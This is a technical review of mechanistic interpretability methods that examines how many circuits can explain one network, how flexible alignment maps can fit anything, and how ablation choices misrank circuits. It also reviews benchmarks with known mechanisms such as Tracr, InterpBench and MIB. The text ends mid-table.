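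They also started from the procedure. Under their assumptions, a network of this depth could implement 56 different XOR formulas. They picked two and searched for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. Both formulas fitted perfectly, and the search found 159 ways to match them to the network, not counting matches already covered by a broader one. Interchange interventions separated the two procedures in the example above, but they did not separate these two formulas once the researchers were free to choose the neurons.

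The total of 45,543 overstates the number of distinct explanations, because circuits are counted separately even when they differ by only one spare connection or carry out the same procedure in different neurons. But two different formulas both passed, which double counting can't explain.

Larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from procedures. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between a procedure and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

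Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This makes sense because a network that has to do more with the same neurons has less room for alternatives. The toy results may therefore overstate the problem for language models, which do many things, but language models also have far more components. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

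They also tried a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They could list the circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 that worked. Each of these, combined with all of the earlier layers, is a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit did not break these ties. They also question whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node.

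Testing on unusual inputs doesn't always help to choose between explanations either. Later experimenters listed every circuit in an XOR network with only two neurons per hidden layer, and again found several with perfect scores. They compared the best two on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, such as 10 in place of 1. When they had trained the network with noise, the tests did not distinguish the two circuits. When they had trained it with almost no noise, one circuit did better on the noisy inputs and the other did better on the out-of-range inputs.

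### Alignment maps that can fit anything

In larger networks, an intermediate value may be spread across many neurons. To test for such a value, researchers use an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into the variables of a proposed procedure. They apply the map, replace one variable's value with its value from a donor prompt, apply the map in reverse to get new activations, and run the rest of the network. Most researchers use only linear maps because they assume that the network represents each variable along its own directions in activation space.

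Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is empty without a restriction of this kind. For any procedure and any network, there is some map under which the network passes every interchange intervention. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, at every layer.
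- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the procedure's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Roughly speaking, if no two inputs share the same activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations. If every output can also be produced by some set of activations, the map can carry out the procedure itself by selecting activations that produce whatever output the procedure requires.

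Such maps might exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their proposed procedure checks whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the name accordingly. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models had not learned anything. Their activations only preserved information about the prompt, so the trained map must have supplied the rest of the procedure.

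Linear maps gave more sensible results. For the largest model, a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own during training and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

The non-linear maps passed when tested on prompts that Sutter and colleagues had kept out of training, so ordinary held-out data would not have exposed the problem. But their accuracy was low when the test prompts used names absent from the training prompts. If a map had captured how a model chooses between names in general, we would expect it to work for new names too.

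In practice, not every procedure was easy to fit. Sutter and colleagues also studied a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and answers yes if the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. One proposed procedure copies the first vector and uses it later to compute the answer. Accuracy for this procedure stayed around 50% even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small.

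### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Random networks are a problem for explanations of features as well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from the two kinds of network can get similar scores. A high score on such a metric is therefore poor evidence that training produced the features. Random transformers may score well because they still pass along information about their input, so a feature might respond reliably to one particular word. A description of that feature could be accurate without describing anything the model had learned.

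Some researchers call false positives like these the "dead salmon" effect. The name comes from a brain-imaging demonstration in which a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity because the analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons. They argue that if a method finds mechanisms where there are none, then finding one in a trained model is little evidence that the mechanism is real.

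Aswal and colleagues describe a related case involving CODI, a method that trains a model to compress written reasoning steps into internal vectors. Earlier researchers had decoded correct intermediate results from these vectors on arithmetic problems and concluded that the model used them as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues decoded correct intermediate results even more often from their control model, which had fixed, learned tokens. The control was not strictly a "dead salmon", a term they take from Méloux and others, because it could solve about a quarter of the problems. But it lacked CODI's way of feeding each vector back into the model, so decoded results can't be evidence that this feedback produces the reasoning.

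### Does restricting the maps solve the problem?

The usual reply to Sutter and colleagues is that researchers should limit which maps they accept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends a version of this reply. The paper accepts that, in a minimal sense, every sufficiently large network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Anyone with the right map can control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But the paper argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations, and that only some maps are useful for this.

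In its main example, a child is shown two shapes and two faces and learns to judge whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child computes "same" or "different" for each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map contrived to fit the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. The paper cites evidence that variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models behave on changed versions of a task, such as when a price is in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

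This is a good argument for restricting maps, but it doesn't establish which restriction is correct. Some networks seem to represent information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss that information. Sutter and colleagues call this the "non-linear representation dilemma" and recommend choosing the restriction case by case.

### How linear maps can mislead

Linear maps can also find variables that a network does not use. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described one way this happens, which they called an interpretability illusion. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is −1 or +1 depending on the input, but it has no effect on later layers. The second determines the output, but it is 0 on every normal input. Swapping either neuron's value between two runs does not change the output.

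Suppose a researcher instead swaps the activations along the diagonal between the two neurons. If the main run has activations (−1, 0) and the donor run has (1, 0), the swap adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The second neuron's activation is now 1, so the output changes. The researcher seems to have found a variable that carries information from the input to the output, although the network has no such connection.

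Makelov and colleagues considered these explanations unfaithful because the swap depends on activity that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a real variable can also lie at an angle to the ignored directions, so a swap that uses those directions doesn't prove the explanation wrong. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the explanations could still predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues describe the dispute as resolved by being clear about what an explanation is for. That seems too generous to the reply, since controlling a model's output doesn't show that the model normally produces it the way the explanation describes.

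Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that the problem can arise without a normally silent neuron. One direction in the activations may separate inputs by some property, while an unrelated direction changes the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can combine the two into a single variable, which they call a parasite feature, if the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated clusters. As an example, they trained a map on Pythia 1B that makes the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "The woman next to the counter" would lead to "are". English has no such rule, so a model does not need one to predict verbs correctly.

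Their second case involves an explanation that, unlike the first, researchers had seriously proposed. In 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to more than 9, so a 1 carries over to the tens. Mueller and colleagues had suggested that a language model might store this carry as a separate variable. If so, replacing it with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a map that makes swaps like this work well in Llama-3.1-8B. The map is a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear map on two dimensions, so it is only slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use.

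They then removed those two dimensions from the model's activations, and accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, plus or minus 0.13. They could also use the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which is hard to explain if the map had found the model's real carry.

This is good but inconclusive evidence against the carry explanation. The drop of 0.3 percentage points is small but larger than the variation among the random removals. Other components could also compensate for the missing dimensions, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

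### Are different circuits really different?

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. This differs from the cases discussed so far, in which several explanations pass and at most one is right. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in five Pythia models, using a task in which the model copies a sequence. For example, the right continuation of "A B C D … A B C" is "D". They sorted tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each model, producing 75 circuits.

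The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and contained different edges. To test whether the models copy rare words by a different mechanism, Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on tokens from the other frequency bands. They found that the edges specific to one band helped on the others as well. A core of edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Interchange interventions between bands also worked. Repeated runs of ACDC on the same band produced different circuits too, so many of the differences seem to come from how the algorithm selects among redundant edges.

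Makou and colleagues checked that their test could detect a real difference, because a test that never finds one would have given the same result. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and performance, as they should have.

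Researchers may miss such differences, depending on how they run the circuits. Many keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one of them. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections ACDC had selected. The extra connections can make a poor circuit look faithful, and can make two different circuits behave alike by restoring connections that one of them lacks.

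These results suggest that counting circuits, as Méloux and colleagues did, is a poor way to count mechanisms. The shared core explains most of what the circuits do, and the rest may be a by-product of the search. But the evidence does not establish that there is only one mechanism. The transfer test could easily miss an advantage smaller than 0.013 to 0.026 accuracy points, depending on the model, and the study did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. A core that appears in most runs may reflect a consistent bias in ACDC. Even a single core could have several interpretations, as the tiny XOR circuits did.

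### Same answers for different reasons

Different models can also give the same answer without reaching it in the same way. This matters when researchers study an open model to explain a closed one, whose internals they can't access. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on classification tasks. They measured how closely the models agreed in their predictions and in which parts of the input mattered. To find which parts mattered, they deleted one part at a time and recorded how the prediction changed.

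Across all inputs, the models agreed much more on their predictions than on which parts mattered. The gap narrowed when Chlenski and colleagues grouped inputs by their correct answer, and it reversed on inputs that both models got right.

The reversal suggests that much of the agreement on predictions came from the models getting the same answers right. Suppose two models' log-odds for "yes" average about +3 when the correct answer is "yes" and −3 when it is "no", with unrelated variation around those averages that has a standard deviation of 1. If both answers are equally common, the correlation between the models' log-odds is 0.9 overall but zero among inputs with the same answer. A high overall correlation therefore would not show whether the same inputs are difficult for both models.

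Deleting words is also a purely behavioural test, since it requires no access to a model's internals. When two models agree on a full prompt but respond differently to a deletion, someone who tested enough shortened prompts could tell them apart from their outputs alone. Such models are therefore more like two explanations that researchers have not tested widely enough than like the two XOR procedures, which no input can separate. Attention patterns, which are internal to the models, were very similar across models but only weakly predicted which parts of the input affected the answer.

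### When is more than one explanation good enough?

A pragmatist would reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. On this view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, researchers should judge explanations by whether they help people predict or control a model. Physicists, for example, describe mechanical systems using either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics. The two are based on different underlying quantities but lead to the same experimental predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

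The two XOR procedures differ from this case because they predict different results when someone changes an intermediate value. They are interchangeable for someone who only wants to know the network's output, but not for an engineer who wants to know what will happen if one neuron fails. Any of several explanations is good enough if they all lead to the same answer to the researcher's question. If they lead to different answers, the researcher needs a test for which they predict different results.

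*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that if the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one model at one time, there is little reason to demand more than a map that gives control over that behaviour. But researchers usually see only a small sample of what a model can do, and they often want to predict its behaviour on other inputs or after further training. Explanations that agree on the sample may give different predictions in those cases.

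The carry-one map is adequate for changing Llama's answers by 10, but it would be a bad guide for repairing a mistake in the model's addition, because removing the two dimensions the map relies on barely affects the model's ability to add.

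## Can the score prefer the worse of two circuits?

When several circuits earn the same faithfulness score, researchers can at least see that the score does not distinguish between them. It is a worse problem if the score ranks one circuit above another that reproduces the model's behaviour better. A better search method would not solve this, because researchers who used the score to select from the circuits it found would still discard the better one.

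### How an ablation changes a circuit's inputs

A circuit's components also take input from outside the circuit, so ablating everything else changes what they receive and therefore what they compute.

Suppose component D outputs "yes" if its inputs add up to more than 5. Component A sends it 4 when the right answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no", while component E always sends it 3. The totals are 7 and 3, so D is always right. A researcher proposes a circuit of A and D, leaving out E because its signal never varies. Under mean or resample ablation, D still receives 3 from E and the circuit works. Under zero ablation, the totals fall to 4 and 0, and D outputs "no" every time. If half of the right answers are "yes", the circuit scores 50%, less than a cruder circuit that gets 70% of prompts right without needing E.

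Resampling can cause the same problem if E's signal varies. Suppose E sends 3 on long prompts and 1 on short ones, and A normally makes up the difference. If a researcher replaces E's signal on a long prompt with its signal from a short one, D receives at most 4 + 1 = 5 and never outputs "yes".

Geng and colleagues call this change in a circuit's inputs "context distortion", and they suspect that faithfulness partly rewards circuits for tolerating it.

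### One circuit, many scores

Researchers already knew that the choice of ablation affects the score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored several published circuits, including the IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the original study. The score rose when they ablated individual edges instead of whole attention heads, and fell when they used resampling instead of averages or ignored the circuit's claims about which token positions matter. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating individual edges at specific positions, the combination closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

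For a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays, resampling reduced accuracy to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible sports. The donor prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement signals pointed to a wrong answer. Resampling can therefore add misleading information as well as remove useful information.

Mean ablation avoids this but has its own distortion. A commenter on the forum version of *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* describes resampling and mean ablation as low-compute approximations of the circuit's average result over all possible replacement signals. Resampling tries one signal, while mean ablation runs the circuit once on the average signal. In the example above, if E's signal is equally likely to be 3 or 1, the average is 2. On a long prompt whose answer is "yes", D then receives 6 and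 is right every time, whereas with resampled signals it is right only half the time.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly defines the task. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Under mean ablation, the average activations already supply the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name.

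Miller and colleagues found the same dependence in a small transformer compiled from a known program that reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resampling preserves it, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing three search methods that relied on resampling, and none of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues instead treated the resampling circuit as correct and made every method work on individual edges, all three fully recovered that circuit.

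These results do not show whether the ablation affects which circuit researchers choose. If zero ablation lowered every score by the same amount, they would still choose the same circuit.

### Comparing circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of circuits with the same number of components, so that neither had the advantage of size. They gave each circuit two scores:

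- **F, or faithfulness,** is the negative of the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, averaged over 100 validation prompts. Researchers can compute it under resampling, mean or zero ablation.
- **Q, or held-out behaviour,** is normally the percentage of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes, on 100 different prompts. Geng and colleagues always measured it under resampling, with three donor prompts for each test prompt.

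Higher is better for both Q and F. If one circuit has the higher Q but the other has the higher F, the faithfulness score has misranked the pair.

Four of the tasks used pretrained language models and published circuits. They were IOI, the greater-than task, completing a Python function's documentation (Docstring) and predicting the letters of an acronym. The other ten came from InterpBench, a benchmark of small models with known mechanisms. Geng and colleagues call each published or known circuit a "reference".

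To test the score without involving a search method, they made new circuits by editing the references. In each edit, they replaced between one component and 75% of the components with the same number from elsewhere in the model. For IOI, this produced 180 edited circuits and 16,110 pairs. The table gives the percentage of edited pairs that F misranked in each language-model task. The figure in brackets is the average loss in Q from choosing the circuit with the higher F.

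| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.75 points) | 24.7% (6.27) | 19.5% (14.99) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.21) | 6.2% (1.09) | 53.4% (25.52) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.46) | 12.7% (3.63) | 18.6% (5.46) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.01) | 20.2% (15.70) | 33.8% (25.48) |

The circuits and their Q values are the same in every column, so the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on the greater-than task comes entirely from changing the ablation used to compute F. On the InterpBench tasks, F misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of edited pairs under resampling.

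The most extreme result came from InterpBench task 93. Under zero ablation, F misranked 129 of 180 comparisons between the known mechanism and an edited circuit, with an average loss of 61.29 points. In 30 of the edited circuits, the researchers had replaced 83 of the 111 edges. All 30 scored higher than the known mechanism, although their average Q was 10.78%, compared with 99.89% for the known mechanism.

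The size of the differences in F suggests why this happens. Across the InterpBench tasks, in a quarter of the misranked comparisons with a reference under zero ablation, the two circuits' KL divergences differed by more than 48. A circuit that gave equal probability to 64 answers would have a divergence of at most 4.2, the natural logarithm of 64. A difference of 48 therefore requires a circuit that puts almost all its probability on wrong answers for at least some prompts. The known mechanisms probably did this without their usual inputs, while the scrambled circuits spread their probability more evenly and so received a smaller penalty.

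### Circuits from real search methods

Researchers normally choose among circuits that a search method has found, rather than randomly edited ones. Geng and colleagues therefore ran four methods 30 times on each task. These were ACDC, EAP-IG, its simpler predecessor EAP, and Edge-SP, which uses training to learn which edges to keep. Geng and colleagues fixed every circuit at the size of the reference and compared only circuits from the same method. These are the results for the four language-model tasks, again with the average loss in brackets:

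| Method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The rates under resampling, from 13.2% to 24.4%, are higher than those for edited circuits. This is probably because some edited circuits are badly damaged and easy to recognise, while a search method tends to return circuits of similar quality.

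Similar quality also makes most mistakes small. Over all four methods, F misranked 959 of 5,316 pairs under resampling, with a median loss in Q of 0.67 points. In most of these tasks, Q comes from 300 answers (100 prompts with three donors each), so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Another 100 prompts could easily reverse the order of two circuits that close. If two circuits are really equally good, chance alone will make F and Q disagree about half the time, apart from ties. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference in Q for these rates, so the rates include many pairs whose true order is uncertain.

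Choosing the circuit with the higher F meant losing at least 5 points in only 36 pairs (0.7%) under resampling, but in 506 pairs (9.5%) under zero ablation. The case against zero ablation is therefore strong, but the evidence that resampling leads researchers to much worse circuits is weaker than the headline rates suggest.

Changing the formula for F did not help much. On the same pairs under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0%, the logit difference 16.4% and a similar measure based on probabilities 17.6%. Requiring all three measures to agree would still leave some misrankings. Counting each pair once for each ablation, all three ranked the circuit with the lower Q higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and in 144 of these its Q was lower by at least 5 points.

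### Is Q a fair judge?

Q is also a self-referential score that requires an ablation, so context distortion can affect it too. Using resampling for Q also gives resampling an advantage over the other ablations used to compute F. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q under zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method.

On the greater-than task, Q is the percentage of answers in which the predicted year is later than the starting year, so a circuit can score 100% even if it predicts different years from the model.

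Because the InterpBench mechanisms are known, we can use them to check Q without relying on the language models' published circuits. Q was high for all ten InterpBench reference circuits, between 97.33% and 100%, whereas zero-ablation faithfulness was often low for circuits known to be right. Q also usually fell as the edits grew. On task 113, it dropped from 99.93% for the reference to an average of 3.11% for circuits with 75% of their edges replaced.

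A circuit can have a high Q without containing the right mechanism. On task 111, circuits with three-quarters of their edges replaced still agreed with the model on 90.19% of answers, compared with 97.33% for the reference. The model may give the same few answers to most inputs, which would make agreement easy.

Another circuit can also have a higher Q than the known mechanism. On InterpBench task 2, the circuits from EAP-IG had an average Q of 100%, while the reference had 97.78%. Under zero ablation, the reference had a higher F in all 30 comparisons, and all 30 are misrankings by Geng and colleagues' definition.

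The EAP-IG circuits aren't necessarily wrong. InterpBench specifies which components a mechanism uses, and Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge from those components to run the mechanism edge by edge. This expanded task 2's reference from 14 edges to 177. A search method could find the original 14 and choose better edges for the other 163. Makou and colleagues found that extra edges like these can make a circuit look much more faithful, so the added edges may also contribute to the references' high Q values. Geng and colleagues did check that the expanded references gave the same answers as the benchmark's own versions.

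Q is therefore good evidence of which circuit reproduces the model's answers under resampling, but not of which circuit contains the model's mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### What the Docstring circuit's 34% means

The published Docstring circuit agreed with its model on only 34% of answers, compared with 99% for the IOI circuit. The circuit may leave out much of what the model uses, or the ablation may disrupt the circuit. Miller and colleagues' results give both explanations some support. When they ablated individual edges, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resampling, which is the method behind Q. The circuit also did worse when they ablated every token position it leaves out, which suggests that the model does relevant computation at those positions.

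In either case, the published circuit is a poor substitute for ground truth on this task, and a different circuit could be an improvement. The search methods' circuits were not much better, with average Q values between 27.93% and 37.19%. Docstring accounts for 294 of the 959 misranked pairs under resampling, so in almost a third of those pairs, the supposedly better circuit probably still gave a different answer from the model most of the time.

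### When F and Q should disagree

Some disagreement between F and Q is normal and doesn't mean that either score is faulty, because F compares probabilities while Q compares only the chosen answers. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first has a KL divergence of only 0.007 but chooses "John" instead of "Mary". The second chooses "Mary", as the model does, but has a divergence of 0.69 because it is far too confident. F is therefore higher for the first circuit, and Q is higher for the second.

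The first circuit may well be the better one for explaining why the model is uncertain. If we call every such disagreement a misranking, we assume that choosing the same answer as the model matters more than matching its probabilities.

This difference between the scores exists under every ablation, so it can't by itself explain why misranking on the greater-than task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. It also can't easily explain why the known mechanism scored worse than circuits that almost never agreed with the model. Those results are much better evidence of distortion than the 13.2% to 24.4% found under resampling.

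### Putting the missing signals back

If the replacement signals cause misranking, restoring some of the original signals should correct it. Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits found by the search methods, half from language models and half from InterpBench. The two circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in Q, and F had misranked them on both the validation and the held-out prompts.

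For each prompt, they recorded the intact model's signals, then put some of these back in place of the replacement signals wherever either circuit left out the connection. They grouped the connections by the component that receives them and restored between 5% and 80% of the groups, making up to 50 attempts per pair. An attempt counted only if the same restored connections reversed the ranking on both the validation prompts and the held-out prompts.

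This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that F had misranked under resampling. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups, which were typically the missing inputs to a single component. Geng and colleagues suggest that search methods should also identify the outside signals a circuit depends on, such as E, which component D depends on in the earlier example.

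The circuits stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that signals from outside them can determine which one scores higher. It is weaker evidence that the original rankings were wrong, because a restored signal may contain information that the circuit should have computed itself. If researchers restored every missing signal, both circuits would match the model perfectly, whatever they contained.

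Geng and colleagues also did not run the important control of trying the same procedure on pairs that F had ranked correctly. Many of the original differences in F were small, with a median of 0.04 among the misranked language-model pairs under resampling. With 50 attempts, restoring signals might reverse many correct rankings too. The 96 reversals would then show that rankings are fragile rather than that restoration corrects them. The 96% is also not an estimate for misrankings in general, because Geng and colleagues chose persistent ones.

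At least four of the reversals went against the known mechanism. In each of InterpBench tasks 2, 58, 82 and 103, one selected pair consisted of the reference circuit and an EAP-IG circuit with a Q of 100%. The reference originally had the higher F, but the EAP-IG circuit had the higher F after Geng and colleagues restored some of the model's signals. They count these four reversals as repairs because they define the better circuit by Q.

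## Which references can be trusted, and for what?

Geng and colleagues could compare their scores with known mechanisms only because other researchers had built the InterpBench models around chosen circuits. A system like this is a trustworthy reference if it meets three conditions:

- Someone knows its mechanism without relying on the method under test.
- The system really uses that mechanism, rather than reaching the same outputs in another way.
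- It resembles the models that researchers want to understand.

None of the references now in use fully meets all three.

### A precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists also have no known correct explanation of the brain to check their findings against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) pointed out that even with enormous datasets, neuroscientists could not evaluate whether the insights from their algorithms were correct. Jonas and Kording therefore applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor, because engineers understand such a chip at every level and an experimenter can intervene on any part of it.

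The chip easily meets the first two conditions, since its designers did not need neuroscience to know how it works, and it has no other way to run its programs. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* says that researchers would still have "a long way to go" to explain a chip after recording its local field potentials (the combined electrical activity of nearby units) or disabling units and watching what changed, which is the chip's version of ablation. However, a chip is not much like a brain, so a method could fail on one and work on the other.

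### Compiling a program into a transformer

A transformer's mechanism can also be designed. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that converts a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what transformers can do. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

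One program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", it first marks each "x", which gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles a program like this in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It works out which values each operation could produce.
3. It turns each operation into a feed-forward network or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
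4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each part comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices.

In the example, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the proportion. One feed-forward network and one attention head perform all the computation.

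We can know how this model works without an interpretability method, and the model contains no other mechanism that could compute the answer. But the program doesn't determine which connections belong in the circuit, because that depends on the ablation, as Miller and colleagues found with this program.

Compiled models bear little resemblance to trained language models. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition because every variable has its own directions. They also lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most language models use.

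Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained only a matrix W that translates between the original stream and the smaller one. Training minimised

output error + Σ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖²,

where hᵢ is the output of layer i in the compiled model and ĥᵢ is the corresponding output in the compressed one. The second term penalises the compressed model for computing the answer differently. For the "x" program, they could reduce the 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance.

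Compression preserved the mechanism less well for a program that sorts numbers. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed around 0.8. The compiled model stored each number's target position as a category, with a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. Training had changed part of the mechanism despite a penalty on such changes, so the program no longer exactly described the compressed model.

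### Training a network to use a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) accepted that a more natural model needs trained weights, and designed the training to enforce a target mechanism. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 small transformers. The target mechanism is a Tracr program for 85 of them and a simplified IOI circuit for the other.

The researchers assign each part of the program to a component of an untrained network, leaving some components unassigned. They then train the network with interchange interventions, penalising it whenever a swap affects its output differently from the program's. Earlier researchers introduced this method as interchange intervention training.

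It has a loophole, because it never tests the components without a job. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up the outputs of components A, B and C. Only A has a job, and it correctly outputs 3x + 2. But B outputs x and C outputs −x, which cancel.

If the main input is 1 and the donor is 4, replacing A's output gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the program predicts. Replacing B's output instead gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although the answer should still be 5. B therefore affects the output, but training that only replaces A's output cannot reveal this.

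Gupta and colleagues' "strict" version closes the loophole. For each pair of main and donor inputs, it computes three losses:

- **Interchange loss:** replace the value of one assigned component in both the program and the network, and penalise any difference between their outputs.
- **Strictness loss:** replace the value of one spare component in the network, and penalise any departure from the right answer to the main input.
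- **Behaviour loss:** run the network without any replacement, and penalise wrong answers.

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed every test of the first two kinds on validation data, and measured how often replacing each component's value changed the output. In 12 of these models, no spare component had a measurable effect, and in the other four, the most any changed was 9% of outputs. Networks trained without the strictness loss often had spare components with large effects.

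### How idle are the idle parts?

A spare component can still contribute a constant that the rest of the network depends on. Strict training can't detect this dependence, because swapping in the donor's value leaves the constant unchanged, whereas zero ablation removes it.

This seems to happen in practice. In one of the models, setting the median spare component to zero changed 75% of outputs, but replacing its value with a donor's had no measurable effect. Ablating all the spare components at once also greatly reduced accuracy on some tasks, especially those with numerical answers. These constants may partly explain why known mechanisms scored so badly under zero ablation in Geng and colleagues' tests.

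Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Most of the spare components with large effects under zero ablation varied very little between inputs, which supports the view that the method is unreliable here, though a few remain unexplained. I would therefore trust an InterpBench circuit to explain why the model's answers differ between inputs, but not to list everything the model needs to run.

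This reference is also only partly independent of the methods it is used to test. Researchers chose the circuit in advance, but their evidence that the network uses it comes from interchange interventions, which search methods such as ACDC also use. Researchers could therefore miss the same thing about a network both when they certify the reference and when they test a method against it. They also know the mechanism only at the level of whole attention heads and feed-forward networks. They know what a head should contribute, but the head could compute this in several ways.

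InterpBench's models resemble ordinary trained networks more closely than Tracr's do. Their weights have a much more similar distribution, and when Gupta and colleagues ablated the parts that ACDC rejected, the effect on accuracy was also more similar. But the models are tiny, and each performs only one task. The IOI model, for example, has six layers with four heads each and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

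InterpBench can still distinguish between methods that looked alike before. ACDC and subnetwork probing had done about equally well on published circuits and a few Tracr models, but ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench's main models (p ≈ 0.0004). ACDC and EAP-IG were not distinguishable on those models.

### Edge recovery in MIB

MIB covers four language models and four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It has a private test set to discourage researchers from tuning their methods to the test. For IOI, that set contains names and objects missing from the public data. Mueller and colleagues know the mechanism only for a fifth model, which they used the InterpBench method to train to implement a simplified IOI circuit.

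For that model, they can check directly whether a search method finds the right edges. They measure this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit gets a higher importance score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average. Unlike faithfulness, AUROC doesn't require running the circuit with the rest of the model ablated.

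The table compares this measure with CMD, the average gap between a method's circuits and the full model (lower is better), on the same task in GPT-2 small.

| Search method | Edge recovery, known IOI circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small on IOI |
|---|---|---|
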